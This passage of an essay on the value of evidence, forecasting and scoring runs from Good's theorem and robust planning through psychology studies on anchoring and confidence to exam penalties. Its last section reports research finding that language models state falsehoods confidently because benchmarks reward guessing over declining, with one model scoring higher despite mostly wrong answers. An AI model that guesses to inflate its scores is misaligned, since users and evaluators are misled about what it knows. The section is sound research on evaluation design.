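If the surveyor's answer is free and immediate, the archivist can only gain by hearing it. The British statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that this is true in general for someone who reasons perfectly. He was responding to the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence if one based on less is already correct relative to that evidence.

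*Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the answer back further. Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published, and the Polish philosopher Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument in 1931. In one of her examples, a card from an ordinary pack lies face down. The chance that it is a face card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13, or about 23%. Then someone sees a mark on its back and knows that only one in five marked cards is a face card, so the chance is now 20%. Both figures are correct on the evidence behind them. But if a bet that it is a face card costs £22 and pays £100, it looks worth taking at 23% and not at 20%, so someone who looks at the back of the card avoids a bet she would have regretted.

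Good's proof compares looking before acting with acting straight away. Call the possible results of a free observation *E*₁, *E*₂ and so on, and the available actions *A*₁, *A*₂ and so on. Someone who looks first can choose the best action for each result, so her expected value is

Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) × maxⱼ EU(*A*ⱼ given *E*ₖ),

where EU is the expected value of an action. Someone who acts straight away has to choose one action to cover every result, and the best she can expect is

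maxⱼ Σₖ P(*E*ₖ) × EU(*A*ⱼ given *E*ₖ).

The first amount can't be smaller than the second, because the person who looks can still choose the same action whatever she sees. If one action is best for every result, the two amounts are equal and the evidence is worth nothing for the decision.

This can happen when a surveyor is unreliable. Suppose he is right only 60% of the time, whether the drain is sound or blocked. If he reports that it is sound, there is still a 40% chance that it is blocked, and the risk of a flood is 0.124. That is above the threshold, so the archivist would rent the room whatever he said, and she shouldn't pay him anything. If he is right 80% of the time, a report that the drain is sound lowers the risk to 0.072. She would then leave the papers where they are, and his report is worth £1,400. His report has value to her only if he is right more than about 69% of the time.

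A soldier writing as "Indy" described the same problem in a comment that became Club Troppo's *Useable knowledge in the army* (2011). Intelligence officers can give a commander a lot of information that doesn't help him choose. Knowing that a target was in the western half of a city of 400,000 last month is of little use if the commander needs to know which block the target is in now.

Good's result assumes that the reasoner revises her credences by the rules of probability and then takes the best action, that the observation is free, and that making it does not affect what the actions lead to. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes several cases in which the theorem fails. In the simplest, a reader would rather read a crime novel than a biography because she enjoys the suspense. She should refuse a free plot summary, since it would spoil the novel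 and make the biography the better choice.

According to Wheeler, the traditional reply is that such exceptions hide a cost of learning. This fits the novel well, since the summary costs the reader her suspense. It is harder to apply to another of Schwarz's cases. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes you would pick if you had no reason to prefer either, and has put $1 in that box. You are then offered a note that names the box with the money and is 90% likely to be right. If you ignore the note, you will pick the box she expected and get the dollar. If you read it, you will follow it, and your expected gain falls to 90 cents. (Schwarz assumes here that people judge an option by what it causes.)

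The drain is in the same state whether or not the archivist asks about it, so she needn't worry about either case. A bigger difficulty is that she is not an ideal reasoner. Indy thought that poor information makes commanders feel justified when they aren't, and that they decide better if they discard that information. He called this well known but cited no evidence for it. An ideal commander would give such information the little weight it deserves. Good's proof can't establish whether real commanders can do that, because the answer depends on how people actually reason.

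### Steps that cannot be undone

Evidence matters more when one of the options is permanent. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered whether to develop a natural area when nobody yet knows how much people will value it later. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build there in ten years, but it can't restore the valley after building. If it compares only the expected benefits of building now and never building, it overlooks the possibility of waiting, learning more and then choosing. Arrow and Fisher showed that this possibility adds to the value of preserving the valley, even for someone who isn't averse to risk, and called the added value quasi-option value. More loosely, the *option value* of an action is the value of keeping other choices open.

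The archivist would make the same mistake if she considered only renting the room now and leaving the papers where they are all winter. Renting is £5,000 better than leaving them, but if the surveyor can come at once, waiting for him is £4,000 better than renting.

Option value can also be a reason to act early, as long as the action can be reversed. In the case where 40% of the risk falls before the survey, suppose the landlord will refund £6,000 if the archivist gives up the room after the survey. If the drain is blocked, she keeps the room and has spent £10,000. If it is sound, she takes the refund and moves the papers back, at a cost of £4,000 plus an expected loss of £1,200 for the rest of the winter. Her average cost is £7,600, so the refund is worth £2,400 to her before she knows whether she will use it.

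Waiting is also irreversible when it allows harm that can't be repaired. The archivist keeps her £10,000 while she waits, but a flood in the meantime could destroy the only copy of a parish register. With pollution, both acting and waiting can be irreversible. If a government orders factories to install filters, their cost can't be recovered, but if it lets the pollution continue, it may damage the lake permanently. Whether waiting is the more flexible choice therefore depends on which mistake would be harder to undo and how likely each one is.

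People who can act quickly also have less need to look far ahead. If the archivist could carry everything upstairs in an afternoon, she would hardly need to know the risk for the whole winter. She could check the forecast every morning and move the papers when heavy rain was on the way. According to the American Economic Association's *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (2021), five-day weather forecasts are now as accurate as one-day forecasts were in 1980. She might do better to spend money on a trolley and two helpers than on a better estimate of the winter's rainfall.

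### Actions that do well at any credible risk

The archivist may also find an option that makes the exact risk less important. Suppose waterproof crates cost £3,000 and would cut the damage from a flood to £10,000. Their expected cost, including flood damage, is £3,200 if the drain is sound and £5,800 if it is blocked. Doing nothing would be £1,200 cheaper if the drain is sound, but far more expensive if it is blocked. The crates have a lower expected cost than either the room or doing nothing at any flood risk between about 3% and 70%.

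The crates also reduce the value of the surveyor's answer from £4,000 to £600. If the archivist buys them without asking him, she can expect to spend £4,500. If she hears from him first, she will buy them only if the drain is blocked, and can expect to spend £3,900.

Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, have developed *robust decision making*, a method for finding such options. In slides on power planning, Lempert (2021) contrasts this kind of approach with "predict then act", in which planners predict the future and then choose the best action for it. Under robust decision making, they start with a proposed plan and use computer models to see how it would perform in a very large number of possible futures, so they don't have to agree on a single forecast. They look for the conditions in which the plan fails, change it to cope with them and test it again.

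RAND did this with the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water agency in Southern California that didn't know how climate change would affect its supplies. *Uncertain Futures* reports that the researchers tested the agency's 2005 water plan and nine adaptive strategies against uncertainty about both the climate and the plan's other assumptions. They compared the costs and identified the risks that would make each strategy fail. VerdeXchange's *RAND Releases Report* sums up the agency's problem as "Invest Now or Later?", a question much like the archivist's. The Metropolitan Water District of Southern California has also used such methods since its 2010 plan, according to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*.

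These cases show that public agencies can plan this way. They are weaker evidence that the plans turn out better, because an agency follows only one plan and never sees what would have happened under another.

In a comment at Club Troppo, Indy advised leaders who know little to protect themselves against surprises instead of trying to advance. The economist Paul Frijters replied that he doubted people know how to make things robust. He argued that leaders would have to know nearly everything to prepare for unknown surprises.

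He was attacking robustness in general, and RAND's method avoids part of the objection because its users have to name the dangers they test for. But they can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of. For example, the archivist's crates are robust to any credible risk of a flood but wouldn't help in a fire.

Robust planning doesn't require a precise forecast, but it usually requires a rough estimate, because robust options cost money and someone has to decide how much to spend. In *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Cato Unbound, 2011), the journalist Dan Gardner and the psychologist Philip Tetlock praise New Zealand for constructing buildings that could withstand an earthquake whenever it came. An earthquake in Christchurch in 2011 killed 181 people, while a somewhat larger one had killed hundreds of thousands in Haiti the year before. They also point out that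 builders in a city with few earthquakes would waste a lot of money if they followed Tokyo's standards. To decide how strong a skyscraper should be, builders need at least a rough probability that a major earthquake will hit it.

### "For planning purposes"

Before he became an economist, Kenneth Arrow, co-author of the paper on irreversible steps, was a weather officer in the US Army Air Forces during the Second World War. Mike Norman Economics' *Lars Syll — Why economic forecasting is such a worthless waste of time* (2014) reprints his account. Some of his colleagues had to forecast the weather for the following month. Statisticians in the group found that these forecasts were no better than chance. The forecasters agreed and asked to stop making them. Arrow recalled being told that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them "for planning purposes."

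Other versions of the story differ in the details. In *Arrow, Kenneth Joseph (born 1921)*, a reference entry, the forecasts gave the number of rainy days in areas of air combat, the young statisticians proposed disbanding the group, and the general's secretary took six months to reply. In Gardner and Tetlock's version, Arrow himself warned his superiors. Arrow gave the wording of the reply only as approximate, so the exact phrase doesn't deserve much weight.

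The general was right that he needed an estimate, because an air force has to decide where to send aircraft and supplies weeks before it knows whether it will rain. But he didn't need this forecast, which did no better than chance and so had a value of information of zero. He could have used the average number of rainy days in past years, which was about as accurate as far as the statisticians could tell and required no forecasters.

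The average might even have been more accurate. Suppose it rains on ten days in a typical month, and the forecasters predict five days in some months and fifteen in others, without any skill. A planner who always assumes ten days will be wrong only by as much as the weather varies, while one who follows the forecasters will also take on their errors.

Even a forecast with no predictive value can get everyone to plan for the same weather. If the supply officers expect mud and the pilots expect clear skies, their plans won't fit together. But the historical average would coordinate them equally well if the general told everyone to use it.

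People may also want a forecast for comfort or authority. Millner and Heyen (2017) note that being unable to predict the long run can distress people and make them put off planning, and that others may offer certainty when science can't. Hanson, replying to Gardner and Tetlock, argued that people often make predictions to show their authority or which side they are on, and care little about accuracy. If an operation fails, the person who planned it may also be glad to blame an official forecast.

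Arrow's account doesn't specify which of these the general had in mind. The general could have tested whether his staff needed the forecast by replacing it with the historical average, clearly labelled as such. If planning went on as before, he could have let the forecasters stop. If his staff still asked for the monthly forecast, they wanted it for some reason other than its information about the weather.

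## What a guess does to the person who makes it and to those who hear it

Good proved that free evidence can't hurt someone who reasons perfectly. But real people may cling to an early guess after better evidence arrives, or believe someone else's guess because that person sounds sure. Psychologists have tested both possibilities, mostly with questions whose answers were available within minutes.

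### Blurred pictures

In *Interference in Visual Recognition* (1964), the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed viewers slides that began out of focus and slowly became clearer. They stopped before the pictures were fully sharp and asked the viewers what they saw. The pictures all stopped at the same degree of focus, but some viewers had started from a much heavier blur. Those who started from the heaviest blur recognised fewer than a quarter of the pictures, while those who started from the lightest recognised more than half. Bruner and Potter thought that people guess what a blurred picture shows and keep the guess until something plainly contradicts it.

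Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff later found the same effect. In *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (2005), they showed line drawings that gradually became clearer to 16 adults and 48 children aged three to five. In every age group, people needed a clearer picture to recognise an object if it had started out very unclear, whether the computer had blurred the drawing, shrunk it, cropped it or covered it with visual noise. But to keep the total viewing time equal, the computer sharpened the very unclear drawings twice as fast. If someone's response was delayed by a second, these drawings would advance by one or two steps and the others by less than one, which may explain part of the difference.

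Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Object Recognition's Garden Path*, avoided this problem by giving 40 students 15 seconds with every picture. Students who saw only the clearest version of a drawing recognised it 79% of the time, and those who had seen blurrier versions first generally did worse. In another group, the effect persisted when students looked at up to seven other pictures in between. It was much weaker when the researchers built the drawings from coarse black squares instead of blurring them. In earlier studies that used drawings with missing fragments, a short pause or a simple task removed it. So the effect is well established for blur, but other kinds of poor evidence don't always produce it.

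Rohrlich and colleagues also doubt that the guess itself does the harm. They think the viewer groups the parts of the picture wrongly at the start, which rules out the right answer. In an older experiment they describe, people looking at a blurred photograph of a black puppy mistook its shadow for part of its body and guessed that it was a bull, a hog or a grand piano. Someone who has made that mistake can still fail to recognize the puppy after giving up the wrong guess.

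Two findings support them. Their students recognised the next version 44% of the time after writing down a wrong answer and 43% of the time after writing nothing. This isn't a fair test of guessing, because the students chose when to answer and may have had guesses they didn't write down. The other finding comes from Snodgrass and Hirshman, who told people after each picture whether their answer was right. If people held on to a guess only until something contradicted it, hearing that it was wrong should have helped, but it made no significant difference.

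Keeping a guess to oneself may therefore offer little protection. Bruner and Potter didn't ask anyone for an answer until the end, yet the early blur still impaired recognition. People who study thin evidence closely may form a view of it even if they never announce a forecast.

It is less clear that any of this applies to forecasting, which doesn't depend on eyesight. In *Strategic Deception, Counterdeception*, the former CIA officer Richards Heuer applied such experiments to intelligence analysts and mentions that he repeated several of them in training courses. But these were small classroom demonstrations, and he did not report the results. The chapter *Perception* reasonably argues that analysts work in the conditions where seeing accurately is hardest, and they usually can't wait for clearer information.

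### Anchors and early diagnoses

Numerical estimates are prone to *anchoring*, the tendency to stay too close to a starting number. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65, although everyone could see that the number came from a wheel. Richard Klein and colleagues repeated other anchoring questions with 36 groups of participants in *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (2014) and found large effects.

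A guesser comes up with his own number instead of getting it from a wheel, as people did in that experiment. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich studied self-generated starting points in *Putting Adjustment Back in the Anchoring and Adjustment Heuristic* (2001). Many Americans who are asked when George Washington became president start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence. They know this is too early and move forward, but tend to stop before 1789, the correct year. However, 1776 is only a convenient starting point, and nobody in the experiment believed it was the answer.

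Edward Vul and Harold Pashler tested guesses that people believed. In *Measuring the Crowd Within* (2008), they asked people factual questions and later, without warning, asked for a second guess at each. The average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess alone. The gain was larger when the second guess came three weeks later than when it followed immediately, probably because people had moved further from their first answers. This suggests that a first guess influences later ones, but less as time passes. A person can therefore benefit from having guessed, as long as she guesses again and averages the two.

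Mark Graber, Nancy Franklin and Ruthanna Gordon studied 100 cases of diagnostic error for *Diagnostic Error in Internal Medicine* (2005) and found mistakes in the doctors' thinking in 74. The most common was *premature closure*, in which a doctor reached an initial diagnosis and stopped considering reasonable alternatives.

That study included only cases that were errors. It left out doctors who settled on a diagnosis quickly and were right, so it can't show how often an early diagnosis leads to an error. The reviewers also knew what had been wrong with each patient, which makes a neglected alternative look more obvious than it was at the time.

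A newer study avoids both problems. In *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (2023), Dan Ly, Paul Shekelle and Zirui Song examined the records of about 108,000 patients with heart failure who came to US Department of Veterans Affairs emergency departments because they were short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lung. Doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test for a clot when the reason for the visit, which staff wrote down before the doctor came, mentioned heart failure. That is a large gap, since they tested only about 13% of patients overall.

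Over the following month, about the same share of patients turned out to have a clot whether or not the note had mentioned heart failure, so a lower rate of clots does not justify the reduced testing. The researchers did not assign the notes at random, so other differences between the patients may have played a part. Still, the study is good evidence that an early label can narrow what an expert looks for. The doctors got the label from somebody else, so this evidence applies to people who hear a guess.

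### When a wrong guess helps

Teachers often ask pupils to guess before giving them the answer, and in that setting wrong guesses usually help pupils learn. In *Unsuccessful Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Learning* (2009), Nate Kornell, Matthew Hays and Robert Bjork found that people who guessed wrongly before seeing an answer remembered it better than people who saw the question and answer together. Some of their experiments used questions about fictional events, such as which peace treaty ended the "Calumet War", so that nobody could know the answer. In others, they showed people a word such as "whale" and asked them to guess its pair, "mammal". They left the few correct guesses out of the comparison.

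Other researchers have repeated this result and found some of its limits. In *When and Why Do Retrieval Attempts Enhance Subsequent Encoding?* (2012), Phillip Grimaldi and Jeffrey Karpicke found that guessing helped only when the two words were related in meaning. A guess of "ocean" for "whale" at least brings to mind things related to whales.

The delay before people learn the answer matters too. Hays, Kornell and Bjork found in 2013 that a wrong guess about a word pair helped people learn it when the answer followed immediately, but not when it came later. Kornell tested ordinary trivia questions in *Attempting to Answer a Meaningful Question Enhances Subsequent Learning Even When Feedback Is Delayed* (2014), and guessing still helped when people waited up to a day for the answer. A question that makes sense may be easier to keep in mind until then.

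Garvin Brod reviewed prediction as a teaching method in *Predicting as a Learning Strategy* (2021). He argued that people who have made a prediction are more surprised when it fails, and so pay more attention to the correct answer. He also warned that few studies had tested how well the method works. If he is right about surprise, a prediction can help in this way only after the person who made it finds out it was wrong.

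Guessing can do harm when the person who guesses forgets the correction. Alan Baddeley and Barbara Wilson taught words to people with severe memory loss, and reported in *When Implicit Learning Fails* (1994) that the patients learned better when the teaching kept them from guessing. The patients tended to repeat their own wrong answers because they couldn't remember being corrected.

Quick feedback can't fully explain why guessing helps in some experiments and hurts in others. Snodgrass and Hirshman told people immediately that they were wrong, which didn't help. But being told "wrong" only rules out one answer, while Kornell's participants saw the correct one and had no reason to doubt it. The emergency doctors had neither kind of feedback and had to decide for themselves whether the evidence still fitted the first idea.

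The experiments also measured different things. Kornell tested whether people remembered an answer he had given them, while Bruner and Potter tested whether people could find the answer themselves. Even with the same feedback, a guess might help people remember an answer but make it harder for them to find one.

A shopkeeper who guesses next month's sales is more like Kornell's participants. She will have the exact figure in a few weeks, and she will probably remember it if her guess was far off. Someone who guesses the year in which a new industry will become profitable is more like the doctors, because he will get news for years that he could interpret as supporting or contradicting his guess, and the guess may influence which interpretation he chooses.

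### Why an unprompted claim sounds like evidence

In *Logic and Conversation* (1975), the British philosopher Paul Grice explained how listeners work out more than a speaker says. He argued that people in a conversation normally assume the others are cooperating, and he described what they expect as a set of maxims. A speaker should give as much information as the conversation needs and no more, say only what he believes and has adequate evidence for, be relevant, and be clear.

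Suppose a stranger at a bus stop tells you, "The next bus will be forty minutes late." You assume he has a reason to mention it. If he had made up the number, telling you would be pointless and would break the maxim that speakers should have evidence for what they say. So you conclude that he has seen a notice or heard from the driver, although he hasn't said so, and you may start walking.

If you had first asked him, "How late do you think it will be?", the same words would imply much less, because your question explains why he spoke and you may already suspect that he doesn't know. Similarly, X had raised the question about the apples, so X couldn't have mistaken Yudkowsky's "10 to 1000" for a report. A fruit buyer who heard it unprompted might reasonably have thought that Yudkowsky had looked at the tree.

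A precise answer implies that the speaker knows enough to give it. In one of Grice's examples, a man planning a trip to France asks where a friend lives and hears, "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is less precise than he needs, so he infers that the speaker doesn't know which town it is. Charles Zhang and Norbert Schwarz tested this kind of inference with quantities in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days* (2012). People expected an estimate to be more accurate when it came in smaller units, even though the length of time was the same. The effect disappeared when they had reason to doubt that the speaker was following the usual rules of conversation.

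A speaker can add "but I'm only guessing" to keep a listener from taking an estimate as firm, but others may later repeat the figure without the caveat. A title alone can also suggest a firm prediction. Some readers of the 2025 scenario *AI 2027* assumed that the year in its name was one.

### Narrow estimates and confident advisers

Listeners have some reason to like precision, since a precise answer that is nearly right is often more useful than a vague one that is certainly right. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), studied this preference in three experiments in which people ranked estimates from best to worst. They described the rankings as a trade-off between error and width. Let *t* be the true value, *m* the middle of the range and *g* its width. In a simple version of their model, people prefer the estimate with the lowest value of

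|*t* − *m*|/*g* + *α* ln *g*,

where *α* is how much they care about narrowness.

The formula can be applied to Yaniv and Foster's 1997 question about the number of countries in the United Nations, which was 159. The range "140–150" is centered on 145 and is 10 wide, so it scores 1.4 + 2.30*α*. The range "50–300" scores 0.06 + 5.52*α*. The narrow range has the lower, and therefore better, score whenever *α* is above about 0.4. Since 90% of respondents chose the narrow range, the model implies that nearly all of them gave narrowness at least that much weight.

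People who make estimates seem to know that listeners want informative answers. Ackerman and Goldsmith (2008) let people choose how precise to make their answers. Those who knew little often gave more precise answers than they could be confident in, apparently because a range wide enough to be safe would have given almost no information. People could avoid this problem when they were allowed to answer "don't know". Someone who presses an adviser for a figure and won't accept "I don't know" may therefore get a narrow answer that the adviser doubts.

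Dorst and Mandelkern object to psychologists who treat narrow ranges as proof of overconfidence, because a guesser may knowingly give up some accuracy to be informative. If they are right, such a guesser has not misjudged his own knowledge, but a listener who takes the range literally will still expect ranges like it to contain the true value more often than they do.

Paul Price and Eric Stone found a similar preference for confidence in experiments described in *Intuitive Evaluation of Likelihood Judgment Producers* (2004). Participants compared imaginary financial advisers who gave the chances that various stocks would rise. They tended to prefer an overconfident adviser to a well-calibrated one, and they took confidence as a sign of knowledge.

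Confident speakers can lose their advantage in credibility once listeners learn that they were wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility* (2007), Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues asked people to act as jurors. The jurors found a confident witness more believable than a hesitant one until they learned that both had made a mistake. After that, they trusted the witness who had been unsure about the mistaken detail more than the one who had been certain of it.

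People also don't necessarily dislike uncertainty. In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?* (2018), Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons ran 11 studies with 4,806 people, who made forecasts after hearing advice. People rated advisers lower for saying they were "not sure", but not for giving a range or a probability. When choosing between two advisers, they more often chose the one whose advice was uncertain. So an adviser can say firmly that there is a 60% chance of rain without claiming to know whether it will rain. This may explain why people preferred the overconfident adviser in Price and Stone's experiment, if they took his more extreme probabilities as a sign that he understood the market well.

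### Numbers and words

Many officials avoid numerical probabilities because they fear that a number will make a guess look scientific. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly American military officers, and 3,017 people who took paid surveys online. In one experiment, participants read about proposed operations, such as a raid to rescue three hostages in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others that there was a 65% chance. They then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

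People who saw numbers were generally more cautious than those who saw words, whereas false confidence should have made them keener to act. In the online group, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among 199 officials who read only the hostage case, it was 4.52 with numbers and 5.33 with words, while support for waiting was 4.11 with numbers and 3.14 with words. Among the other 208 officials, who read three cases each, support for acting was only 0.10 points lower with numbers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

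Some of this caution may have come from the particular numbers. The researchers converted "unlikely" to 35%, about the middle of its range on an official scale, but an earlier review they cite found that people usually take the word to mean about 16%. People who read the numerical version of the hostage case therefore probably saw a much higher risk to civilians than those who read the verbal version. They also saw a lower chance of success. Their version gave a 65% chance that the hostages were there and an 80% chance of rescuing them alive if they were, or 52% overall. People usually take "likely" and "very likely" to mean 69% and 85%, which would make the overall chance 59%.

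Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information. The experiment is good evidence that a number with this warning doesn't make people reckless, but it didn't test how people respond to the number without the warning.

The same researchers found that the people who made the estimates had more trouble with numbers. Officials and online participants answered 35 questions, such as how likely it was that Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some gave percentages and others chose from seven phrases. The researchers put all the answers on a common scale and measured the squared difference between each probability and the truth. By this measure, the officials who used percentages did 14% worse than those who used phrases. The gap was 6% to 8% when the researchers allowed for other ways people might have understood the phrases.

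Most of the gap came from overconfidence. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points away from 50%, compared with 19 for the phrases. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's worry that his stated probabilities would be worse than his intuitions. But among the more accurate half of participants there was no significant difference between numbers and words, so the problem may be a lack of skill or effort more than the numbers themselves. Training seems to help, since two minutes of it significantly improved officials' judgments in a later study of 1,894 national security officials (Friedman 2025, *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think*).

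Phrases such as "likely" hide differences between probabilities, and Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) found in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* that rounding forecasts can make them less accurate. Listeners also disagree about what the phrases mean. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017) found in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* that people understood the official lists of phrases from the UN's climate panel and from American and British intelligence less well than lists that researchers had based on evidence about how people use the words.

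A listener can't tell from "likely" or "65%" how much evidence the speaker has. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser (2017) distinguish the probability that a judgment is true from the analyst's confidence in it, and note that analysts and decision-makers often struggle to define "confidence". A forecaster might give a 50% chance both to heads on a coin toss and to a candidate's win in a foreign election, but one good poll could change only the election estimate.

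Speakers may also fear that people will stop trusting them if they admit to uncertainty. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues tested this in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). They ran five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, with 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, either alone or with a range or phrase expressing uncertainty. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the figures and the source fell only slightly, and most of that fall occurred when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

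This is encouraging for statisticians, but the figures described facts that somebody had already tried to measure. A range around an unemployment figure suggests careful work, whereas a range of 45 years around the arrival of a new technology may make people think the speaker knows very little.

### Forecasts that nobody can check for years

None of these researchers tested long-range forecasts. In Rohrlich and colleagues' experiments, the longest gap between two versions of a picture was 105 seconds. Vul and Pashler waited three weeks, and Kornell waited one day. Friedman and colleagues asked for a few forecasts, but only about six months ahead. Their hostage raid was fictional, so the people who supported it never learned whether it would have worked.

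Some of the dangers could be greater over decades. Tenney's jurors stopped trusting the overconfident witness because they learned about his mistake. An adviser who confidently names a date thirty years away can keep his audience's trust for most of that time, and may have retired before anyone can check. He also can't learn from the outcome as Kornell's participants did. Other dangers could be smaller. If a first guess loses some of its influence in three weeks, it may have little after ten years, at least on someone who wrote it down and forgot about it.

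A well-known forecaster can't easily forget a date he has predicted, because other people keep quoting it to him. The closest evidence on how committing to a prediction affects a forecaster may be Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard's *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), in which students compared the lengths of lines while other people gave wrong answers. Students who had written down their own judgments beforehand gave in to the others less often. Commitment made them more accurate because the others were wrong. A forecaster who has published a date may resist passing fashions for the same reason, but he may also resist good evidence that the date is wrong.

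To find out which effect is stronger, an experimenter could ask a random half of a group of researchers to publish a predicted date for some distant event. Five years later, she could show everyone the same new evidence and compare how far each half's expectations moved.

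## How scoring treats answering, declining and choosing questions

A pupil who doesn't know an answer can guess or leave a blank, and which is better for her marks depends on how many marks the examiner deducts for a mistake. The same is true of forecasters in a tournament and of the language models behind chatbots, which developers compare by their scores on standard tests.

### When a guess pays

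Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *L* points. If the pupil's chance of being right is *p*, answering earns her on average

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is better than a blank when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants pupils to answer only when their chance of being right is above some threshold *t* can work backwards from this and set the penalty at

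*L* = *t*/(1 − *t*).

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A pupil who is 80% sure expects to gain 0.2 points by answering, and one who is 70% sure expects to lose 0.2. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points for a threshold of 0.9.

With no penalty for wrong answers, the threshold is 0, so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than a blank. This holds even for someone who names a random date as a stranger's birthday and has one chance in 365 of a point. On a question with five options and a penalty of a quarter of a point, a blind guess scores zero on average. A pupil who can rule out one option should still guess, because the average score is then above zero.

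The penalty has the same role as the rent and the flood damage in the archivist's decision, but the examiner can choose it. The rule also depends on the pupil wanting the highest average mark. If she is one point short of a pass and has one question left, she should guess however unlikely she is to be right, because she will fail anyway if she leaves it blank.

### What people gain by withholding answers

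In *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, Koriat and Goldsmith (1996) gave 71 students at the University of Haifa the same 60 general-knowledge questions twice. The first time, the students had to answer every question and say how likely each answer was to be right. The second time, they could leave blanks. Each right answer won them one shekel. A wrong answer cost some students one shekel and others ten, so answering raised their expected winnings only if the chance of being right was above 0.5 for the first group and about 0.91 for the second.

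Some students chose from five options and others had to recall the answers. The recall group got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could leave blanks and lost a shekel for each mistake, 76.4% of the answers they gave were right, but those right answers covered only 38.0% of the questions. Out of 60 questions, that is a change from about 28 right and 32 wrong to about 23 right and 7 wrong. They gave up five right answers to avoid 25 wrong ones, which was a very good trade at a shekel each.

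The heavier penalty raised accuracy to 88.1%, but it reduced the share of questions answered correctly by more than the lighter penalty did. The students who faced it knew more at the start, so Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for that and combined the two kinds of test. In the adjusted results, going from the light penalty to the heavy one raised accuracy from 81.4% to 88.7% and lowered the share of all questions that students got right from 44.6% to 39.1%. People first drop the answers they think are almost certainly wrong, so as they drop more answers, more of those they drop are right.

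The students were more selective when the penalty was heavier, but they didn't adjust fully. Judging by which answers they kept, their average threshold was about 0.61 under the light penalty and 0.84 under the heavy one.

This worked because the students mostly knew which of their answers were right. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith gave 30 students a test that included misleading questions, such as the capital of Australia (Canberra, though many people confidently say Sydney). When the students had to answer every question, they got 11.8% of the misleading ones right. When they could leave blanks, only 21.0% of the answers they gave to those questions were right, although they needed 50% to break even. On ordinary questions in the same test, being able to leave blanks raised accuracy from 27.9% to 75.0%.

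The misleading questions were also harder, which might have explained the difference. To check this, the researchers mixed ordinary questions with very hard ones until the score of students who had to answer every question was about as low, at 11.2%. Students who could leave blanks still reached 63.0% on that set. Being allowed to leave a blank helps people who can't think of any emperor of Rome, because they know they can't, but it doesn't help people who are sure that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

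Deciding which answers to withhold takes both good calibration and what psychologists call *resolution*, the ability to give higher probabilities to right answers than to wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer a 50% chance can be perfectly calibrated, if half of them are right, and still have no idea which ones to withhold.

Outside exams, people can also give a vaguer answer, and Goldsmith and Koriat (1999) extended their account to cover this. A witness who can't tell whether a car was black or navy can say it was dark.

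### Language models that never leave a blank

Language models often state falsehoods fluently and with apparent confidence, which researchers call *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a paper written mostly at OpenAI, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) attribute this to how models' answers are scored. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

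Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, when a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Some facts in that text, such as an obscure person's birthday, appear only once and follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays appear only once, they expect the model at this stage to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors. Later training could teach the model to decline such questions, but developers want high scores on well-known tests. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten popular tests mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gives it partial credit.

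*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, gives an example of the result. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters wrong. It still scored slightly higher than GPT-5-mini, which made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

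This is strong evidence that the incentive exists but weaker evidence that it causes models to hallucinate, since nobody has trained two otherwise identical models under different scoring rules and compared them at this scale.

The proposed remedy is the penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*), with two additions. The instructions should state the threshold, so that a model can guess when guessing is free and decline when mistakes are expensive. And developers should apply this marking to the tests they already care about, because a separate test for hallucination is easy to ignore. (The 2025 paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 0.75 as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the 2026 paper.)

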